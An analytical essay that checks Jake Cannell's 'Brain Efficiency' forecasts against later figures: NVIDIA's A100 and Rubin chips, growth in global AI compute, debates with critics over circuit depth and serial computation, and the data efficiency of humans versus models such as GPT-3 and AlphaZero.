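Rubin is a fair test of the forecast. The figures below come from NVIDIA's *A100 datasheet*, its description of the A100 chip, its Rubin datasheet and its account of Rubin's design, except for Rubin's area, which comes from HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*. NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in its comparisons, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* gives an unofficial figure of 2,300 watts.

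| | A100 | Rubin | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors | 54.2 billion | 336 billion | 6.2 |
| Chip area | 826 mm² | about 1,600 mm² (two dies) | 1.9 |
| Transistors per mm² | 66 million | 210 million | 3.2 |
| Power | 400 W | 1,800–2,300 W | 4.5–5.8 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 288 GB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 11 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 0.312 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 13 |
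| 4-bit operations per second | 1.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 35 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 28 |
| 16-bit operations per joule | 0.78 trillion | 1.7–2.2 trillion | 2.2–2.8 |
| 4-bit operations per joule | 3.1 trillion | 15–19 trillion | 4.9–6.2 |

(The operation counts leave out sparsity, a technique that skips some of the multiplications. NVIDIA's headline figure of 50 × 10<sup>15</sup> for Rubin includes it. NVIDIA's product page also gives a lower bandwidth, 19.2 terabytes per second.)

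Comparing Rubin at 4 bits with the A100 at 16 bits makes it look 112 times faster. That number has four parts:

- 1.9 times as much silicon
- 3.2 times as many transistors per square millimetre
- 2.1 times as much arithmetic per transistor, from better design or higher clock rates
- 8.8 times as many operations from using shorter numbers

Only the second of these, the increase in density, is Moore's law in the strict sense. Density has risen about 3-fold since the A100 came out in 2020, out of the 100-fold increase that Cannell expected. That is a doubling roughly every three and a half years, rather than every two years as in the classic version of the law. Shorter numbers have contributed the most, but they are already down to 4 bits, and engineers can halve that only twice more before they reach one bit.

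Energy use has changed much as Cannell predicted. The A100 uses 7.4 nanowatts per transistor and Rubin uses between 5.4 and 6.8, so power has risen almost as fast as the number of transistors. At Rubin's rate, 3 trillion transistors would use 16 to 21 kilowatts, so his estimate of 10 kilowatts looks optimistic. But 10 kilowatts for one package seems less unrealistic now that NVIDIA's packages have gone from 400 watts to around 2,000 with liquid cooling.

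Operations per joule have improved more than energy per transistor, especially at low precision. Rubin performs about 8 to 10 trillion 4-bit multiply-adds per joule, if each multiply-add counts as two operations. The brain, by Cannell's figures, performs 10 to 100 trillion. The brain's advantage in raw arithmetic per joule has therefore shrunk from between 6 and 64 times to between 1 and 13 times. These are peak rates, so they are a poor guide to the energy needed to fetch weights for a brain-sized network.

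Memory bandwidth has kept up with arithmetic better than Cannell's scaling rule suggests. It has almost kept pace with 16-bit arithmetic, though it has fallen behind 4-bit arithmetic by a factor of about 2.6. NVIDIA achieved this by stacking memory chips in layers next to the processor, which works because memory gives off much less heat than logic. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, the stacks add 2.5 trillion transistors. A Rubin package therefore contains about 2.8 trillion, close to Cannell's 3 trillion, but his figure was for transistors that all switch at gigahertz rates.

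Packages can also grow by adding more processor dies, but this doesn't reduce the energy per operation. NVIDIA's roadmap included a four-die version for late 2027, with twice Rubin's 4-bit performance and a terabyte of memory. HWCooling mentions unconfirmed reports that NVIDIA has cancelled a four-die package because of technical problems. Even with four dies, density would have to increase by another factor of 4.5 to reach 3 trillion transistors.

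Cannell's forecast for transistors is holding up, but it is a poor guide to how much useful work an AI company gets per watt. NVIDIA says a full rack of Rubin GPUs produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation on one large open model. Transistors can't account for most of that gain, which must come mainly from faster memory and networking, lower precision and better software. Cannell's limits on transistors don't determine how much those can contribute.

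### GPUs against human brains

Cannell also estimated that the GPUs NVIDIA produced in 2021 could together perform 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, the same as 5 million brains at 10<sup>15</sup> each. With "200% growth" a year, he expected the total for all GPUs to overtake the total for all human brains in about a decade.

Strictly, 200% growth means tripling, which doesn't fit Cannell's date. Eight billion brains are 1,600 times the 2021 output. Cumulative production passes that level in 2031 if output doubles every year, and in 2028 if it triples. His footnote confirms that he meant doubling, since it divides the growth into 30 times more revenue and 30 times more computing per dollar, which multiply to 900, or about ten doublings.

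Actual growth has been closer to tripling each year. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* gives 3.3 times per year since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. But the total is smaller than Cannell's path implies. Epoch's count had passed the equivalent of 15 million NVIDIA H100s by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and *Largest AI Data Center* puts it at 20.2 million at the end of March.

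An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16 bits and twice as many at 8 bits. The March total therefore equals 20 to 40 million brains, or at most half a percent of humanity. Doubling from 5 million in 2021 would have given about 155 million by the end of 2025. Much of the difference is probably because Epoch counts only AI chips. Cannell later explained in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* that he had counted every GPU, including small consumer cards with too little memory to be much used for AI.

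A gap of 200 to 400 times remains. At a growth rate of 3.3 times per year, AI chips would close it between late 2030 and spring 2031, almost exactly when Cannell expected. At his slower doubling rate, they would close it in 2033 or 2034. If a brain needs only 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, chips growing at the faster rate would close the gap about two years sooner.

This would be parity in arithmetic only. At 8-bit precision, a Rubin matches about 17 brains in operations per second, but its memory holds less than 1/400 of one brain's synapses, so there would be far fewer distinct brain-sized minds.

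Continuing the trend would also take a great deal of electricity. Epoch's 15 million H100-equivalents use over 10 gigawatts, and matching eight billion brains at that efficiency would take 2.7 to 5.3 terawatts. Cannell put the whole world's output at less than 5 terawatts. NVIDIA fits 40,000 of its newer Rubin GPUs into a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts each with everything included, which is about 140 watts per brain at 8 bits. That lowers the total for eight billion brains considerably, to about 1.1 terawatts, but this is still over 80 times what AI chips used in March 2026.

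## Circuits and learning from data

Low-energy, compact operations are only useful if a machine arranges them well. In *Brain Efficiency* Cannell argues that the brain does, with circuits that need few steps and little material for what they compute, and that learn about as much as possible from each observation. He admits that it is hard to be definitive about circuits, and claims only that the evidence he knows of fits high efficiency.

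### The hundred-step argument

People take between 100 milliseconds and a second to recognise what is in a picture. Each step in the cortex takes about 10 milliseconds, which leaves time for between a dozen and a hundred steps. Cannell infers that the cortex learns circuits of nearly minimal depth wherever a shallow circuit is useful. He generalises this from vision to thought. In his view, the cortex and the structures it works with form one general learning system, and the visual areas learn to see only because their input comes from the eyes; with different wiring, they would learn to hear or to use sonar.

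The timing shows that a hundred steps are enough, but not that 20 would be too few or that a circuit with 1,000 steps couldn't do the job with far less material. The generalisation from vision to other tasks is even weaker, because in vision the whole input arrives at once and a fast answer can save an animal's life. People take minutes or hours, or many thousands of steps, to work out a proof or a travel plan, and nobody knows the minimum number of steps for those tasks.

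Engineers' hardware isn't limited to one step every 10 milliseconds, yet they have settled on similar depths. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 61 layers for the largest model in that Chinese series, and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives 93 for Kimi K3, another large Chinese model. This mildly supports Cannell. But a language model writes out its reasoning one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones. A 10,000-token answer from a 93-layer model therefore passes through 930,000 layers in sequence. At 10 milliseconds per step, a brain would need about two and a half hours to take that many steps.

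Cannell also gives evidence about circuit size, drawn from early vision. The retina compresses an image with only a few layers of cells, mostly by comparing each point with its surroundings. The first visual area of the cortex picks out simple local patterns, and artificial networks trained on natural images learn similar ones in their first layers so reliably that their absence often indicates a bug. This is good evidence that early vision is efficient, but weak evidence about parts of the brain whose task nobody can yet specify.

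Cannell's other example is the cerebellum, which he says is built roughly like a three-dimensional crossbar. A crossbar is the most compact analog circuit for multiplying a list of *M* inputs by a matrix. In it, *M* input wires cross *N* output wires, and a device at each crossing stores one weight. In three dimensions, the inputs become a bundle of wires, and each output becomes a flat sheet that the bundle passes through.

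A crossbar is the best layout for an arbitrary matrix, but many useful matrices have a pattern that allows a smaller circuit. For example, a Fourier transform of 1,024 values multiplies them by a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix. A crossbar needs about a million devices to do this, while the fast Fourier transform needs about 5,000 multiplications in ten stages. Cannell mentions a similar case, in which artificial vision networks store one small filter and reuse it all over the image. A brain can hardly do this because each synapse stays in one place. He counts this as a handicap in learning, but it also means that the brain needs a larger circuit.

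### Serial, parallel and in-memory machines

Cannell also argues more generally that serial computing scales badly. A serial machine carries out one instruction at a time. If each instruction needs a value from a random place in memory, a signal has to cross the device first. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross 10 centimetres, so a serial machine of that width can carry out only a few billion such instructions per second, however many transistors it has.

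A parallel machine can use all its parts at once. A square 10 centimetres wide has room for 10<sup>16</sup> elements a nanometre across, so Cannell puts the parallel machine's best-case performance 16 orders of magnitude above the serial machine's. But if memory is separate from the processor, bandwidth grows only with the square root of the chip's area. A machine that computes in memory avoids this limit.

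The ranking is sound for throughput, but the 16 orders of magnitude are unrealistic. At Cannell's figure of 1 eV per operation, 10<sup>16</sup> elements each performing a billion operations per second would use 1.6 megawatts. They would give off over 100 times as much heat per square metre as NVIDIA's Rubin.

Steven Byrnes objected that some good algorithms may need many steps in sequence. For example, an algorithm might process an image with far fewer operations overall but need 1,000 sequential steps. A brain would take 10 seconds to run it, so evolution would not have found it, and its absence from the brain is no evidence that it doesn't exist.

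He gave the example of calculating sin(*x*). With only two clock cycles, a programmer has to store the answers in an enormous lookup table, which would need 4.3 billion entries to cover every 32-bit input. With ten cycles, the program can first reduce the angle to a single turn and use a much smaller table. With 200 cycles, it can calculate the answer using almost no memory. The brain may be full of large tables because it never has 200 cycles. Byrnes suggested that an AI could combine a big parallel processor with a small, fast serial one, but he wasn't sure whether this would help much.

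Cannell agreed that he should have discussed this. He replied that standard counts of operations leave out the energy needed to reach distant memory. Once that is included, he said, a parallel algorithm with local memory generally uses less energy, even if it performs somewhat more operations. But he granted that it needs more memory, and that the pressure for quick answers may partly conflict with saving energy. He thereby conceded much of Byrnes's point, and his energy argument doesn't apply to a serial routine small enough to be stored beside its processor, since it doesn't use distant memory.

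Stockfish, a conventional chess engine with handwritten rules for judging positions, is a real example. When Silver, Hubert and colleagues tested their program AlphaZero against Stockfish in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with a 1-gigabyte table and searched 70 million positions per second. Its table was about 1/125,000 the size of Cannell's estimate for the brain's memory, yet conventional engines had been beating the best humans for years. Chess falls outside Cannell's claim because evolution didn't select for it, but looking several moves ahead is useful for more than chess, and no brain can do it at that speed.

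### The convergence argument

Another commenter, FeepingCreature, thought Cannell was in effect comparing the brain with itself. If a GPU needs about as much arithmetic as a brain to run a brain-like network, that doesn't show how much of the arithmetic is necessary for thinking. Brains and artificial networks might both be wasteful by orders of magnitude. Cannell replied that he was comparing the brain with physical limits and used GPUs only as a reference point. His reply addresses the energy used per operation, but FeepingCreature was asking how many operations thinking requires.

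Cannell's evidence on that question is that evolution and engineering, though very different kinds of search, both arrived at large networks that learn by adjusting weights. Some artificial networks also develop two separate visual pathways, as the brain does. Byrnes considered this convergence weak evidence against a third, much better design. Cannell found it compelling, because evolution comes close to the optimum on many other measures and because AI researchers "really did try many other approaches".

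The two searches were not independent. Researchers took the idea of neural networks from the brain, and Byrnes doubted that they would have invented such networks by now without that example. But *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* points out that many later advances came from mathematics and trial and error, so some of the resemblance is probably real convergence.

A bigger problem is that networks of the same general design can differ greatly in efficiency. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), that model performs about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Pro while using 8 or 16 billion parameters at a time instead of 49 billion. If one company can cut that number by a factor of three to six within a few months while keeping the same general design, having that design is poor evidence that a network is near the optimum.

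### Can synaptic operations be compared with a computer's?

Max H made a related objection in a comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. He argued that a computer's arithmetic rate describes what the whole system can do, while a count of synaptic operations describes only the brain's parts. A computer that performs a million operations per second takes in a million pairs of numbers and returns a million results each second. A person takes minutes to multiply two long decimals, a rate Max H put at less than 0.008 operations per second. He concluded that arithmetic rates and synaptic counts are "fundamentally incomparable", and that only performance on a whole task can be compared.

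Cannell answered that both numbers describe hardware. An A100 has the same capacity whether or not its program is any good, and he said that how well it or a brain uses that capacity depends on circuits and software. This is a reasonable defence of the count, but it means the count can't show how much computation intelligence needs.

*Enabling Physical AI* compares the energy that people and language models use on a whole task, handling language. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at conversational speed and two tokens per word comes to 2 to 6 joules per token. Language models on an NVIDIA A10, an older and modest GPU, used a similar amount or less. However, the comparison includes any model that scores at least as well as "ChatGPT-2", presumably GPT-2 from 2019, which was far below human ability. It therefore shows that machines can produce text with as little energy as people, but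 doesn't show the same for thinking.

The same paper estimates that the brain performs about 20 trillion synaptic operations per joule, which is within Cannell's range. (It gives the number of synapses as 500 billion, but the result requires 500 trillion.)

### Learning from images and words

Cannell's argument about learning from data begins with the theoretical claim that computing power limits how much a learner can learn. A learner with room for *M* candidate models can test them all against each observation, discard about half of them for every bit it receives, and replace them with new ones. After *T* steps it has tested at most about *M* × *T* candidates. If good models are spread evenly among the candidates, error should fall as a power of the computation used. Researchers have measured such power laws in deep learning, and Cannell concludes that neural networks and brains both belong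 to the best possible class of learners.

He cites no such measurement for the brain, and the class is very broad. Halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data if error falls as *D*<sup>−0.1</sup>, where *D* is the amount of data, but only four times as much if it falls as *D*<sup>−0.5</sup>.

His practical comparisons of people and neural networks are more informative. They use ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. Given five guesses per picture, people get about 75% right without training and up to 95% with it. The best networks of 2021 reached about 99% using all the labels. A network that first learned from unlabelled pictures matched trained people using a tenth of the labels, about 100 per category. A person would need around 40 hours to go through that many pictures once, though the network went through them several times. Cannell also estimates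 that a person has seen a billion unlabelled images by age 32, at one per second. His conclusion that networks had "arguably matched" people in vision seems fair for this narrow task.

For language, Cannell says GPT-3 learned from 400 billion tokens, or about 100 billion words, while a person takes in 10 billion words over a lifetime. Both word counts are doubtful. At two tokens per word, 400 billion tokens would be 200 billion words. The human figure assumes a person takes in five words per second, the fastest rate of conversation, nonstop for 64 years.

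Actual exposure is much lower. In a talk transcribed in dig.watch's *Keynote-Surya Ganguli* (2026), the Stanford physicist and neuroscientist Surya Ganguli put human language experience at about 100 million words. BabyLM, a competition for training language models on small amounts of text, sets its upper limit at the same number. Its organisers based the limit on day-long recordings of children, which suggest that a child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. At that rate, a person would hear about 500 million words in 64 years. Heavy readers get more, but Cannell's figure is probably about 20 times too high for most people. With both corrections, GPT-3 was trained on 400 times as many words as a person encounters, compared with ten times by Cannell's figures.

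Cannell could reply that words are only a small part of experience. He estimates that a person takes in 10<sup>15</sup> bits over a lifetime, mostly through the eyes, while GPT-3 was trained on only 10<sup>12</sup> bits of text. He thinks people need fewer words because they already know what the words refer to. That probably explains some of the gap, but people who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so most of the 10<sup>15</sup> bits can't be essential for language.

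### Go and Atari

Cannell estimates that a professional Go player plays about 40,000 games in ten years of training. He says AlphaZero reached champion level after about 4 million positions, or 40,000 games, "matching my estimated human data efficiency". But he derives the 4 million figure from 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which comes to 400 million positions. At his rate of 100 positions per game, that is 4 million games, 100 times as many as the professional plays.

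The published results confirm the larger number. In the 2017 paper by Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero took 165,000 training steps to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Each step used 4,096 positions, for a total of 676 million. The full run of 700,000 steps used 21 million games, so AlphaZero had played about 5 million games by then. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that a later version reached the same point 30 hours into a 13-day run. If its steps were evenly spaced, it had trained on about 276 million positions.

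AlphaZero therefore needed roughly 100 times as many games as human players, rather than about the same number, though it started from random play and had no teachers or books. Cannell already thought that people learn more from each move they imagine. The 2018 account supports this for chess, where a grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision and AlphaZero considers tens of thousands. He makes the same point about EfficientZero, which learned Atari games to human level from two hours of play but evaluated a huge number of imagined states.

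The correction supports his claim that the brain learns efficiently but weakens his claim that deep learning had caught up. It also leaves more room for AI to improve through better learning methods, which need no new hardware.

### Does human-level AI need a brain-sized network?

Cannell expected GPT-style models to need slightly more than 10<sup>14</sup> parameters and a similar amount of data to reach "vague human parity" on benchmarks, based on the scaling trends of the time. He estimated the data at 10 to 100 trillion words, which is 3 to 4 orders of magnitude more than a person gets.

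Cannell's forecast for model size was much too high. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters for the company's latest open model, about 1/36 of his forecast. In October, *月之暗面发布Kimi K3.1 Pro* (邹, 2026) reported that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses only 3% of them for each token.

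Much smaller models can do difficult mathematics. *Think Twice* (2026) describes Logos, a 10-billion-parameter model that one researcher built alone. It solved 64% of the problems from the February 2026 Harvard–MIT contest for secondary-school students. Logos runs every token through its layers twice, which gives it more sequential steps from the same weights. This is the kind of trade Byrnes had in mind. But Logos ranked only seventh among 17 models on its average over 40 benchmarks, so its strength in mathematics doesn't extend to everything.

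The forecast for data has held up better. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 models were trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 18 trillion words. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens for a Korean model, and Ganguli's figure for current AI is about 10 trillion words. These totals are near the bottom of Cannell's range. But 10 to 18 trillion words is still more than 4 orders of magnitude above the 500 million a person gets.

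Developers now train small networks on enormous amounts of text, as figures from *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026) also show:

| Learner | Parameters or synapses | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cannell's forecast for parity | 100 trillion | about 100 trillion | 1 |
| GPT-3 (Cannell's figures) | 175 billion | 400 billion | 2.3 |
| Logos | 10.2 billion | 1.0 trillion | 100 |
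| Qwen3-30B | 30.5 billion | 36 trillion | 1,200 |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | 8.6 billion | 10.5 trillion | 1,200 |
| Smallest K2-Horizon | 1.1 billion | 5.0 trillion | 4,700 |
| A person (500 million words) | 200 trillion | 1 billion | 0.000005 |

The gap in total computation is smaller than the gap in data. *Enabling Physical AI* estimates that training a leading model in 2025 took about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. By Cannell's figures, a brain performs between 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 64 years, counting each multiply-add as two. The model therefore used 2.5 to 25 times as much computation as the brain, but tens of thousands of times as many words.

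So coding and contest mathematics don't require a brain-sized network, at least when text is plentiful. A machine might still need one to learn as much as a person does from as little text, or to gain skills that current models lack. Among those skills, *Enabling Physical AI* mentions long-term learning and coping with an unpredictable physical environment, where a person reduces about 2 gigabytes of sensory input per second to about 10 bits of action.

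Research on learning from less text suggests that some of the gap comes from redundant data. Ganguli explained that large random collections repeat themselves so much that after a billion sentences, the next one adds almost nothing. When his group chose examples that each added something new, error fell exponentially, much faster than the usual power law. Cannell had proposed something similar in 2022, with a small network picking out the informative text for a large one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* credits better data selection for part of that model's gains. Logos was trained on about a twelfth as much text as the median comparable model, though a fifth of its tokens were worked examples for fine-tuning. None of these results comes close to learning from only 500 million words. BabyLM models do learn from that little, but the competition mostly tests grammar and simple comprehension.

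Cannell suggested to FeepingCreature that much larger networks might learn almost proportionally faster, though they would need more computation. If so, the brain's 200 trillion synapses could explain why it learns from so few words. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It finds that mixtures of experts overfit more than ordinary networks when the training text repeats. These mixtures have many more parameters but use only a few of them for each token. The brain is also very large and uses few of its synapses at a time. If it avoids the same problem, it must have some advantage besides size, such as richer input or a better way of learning.
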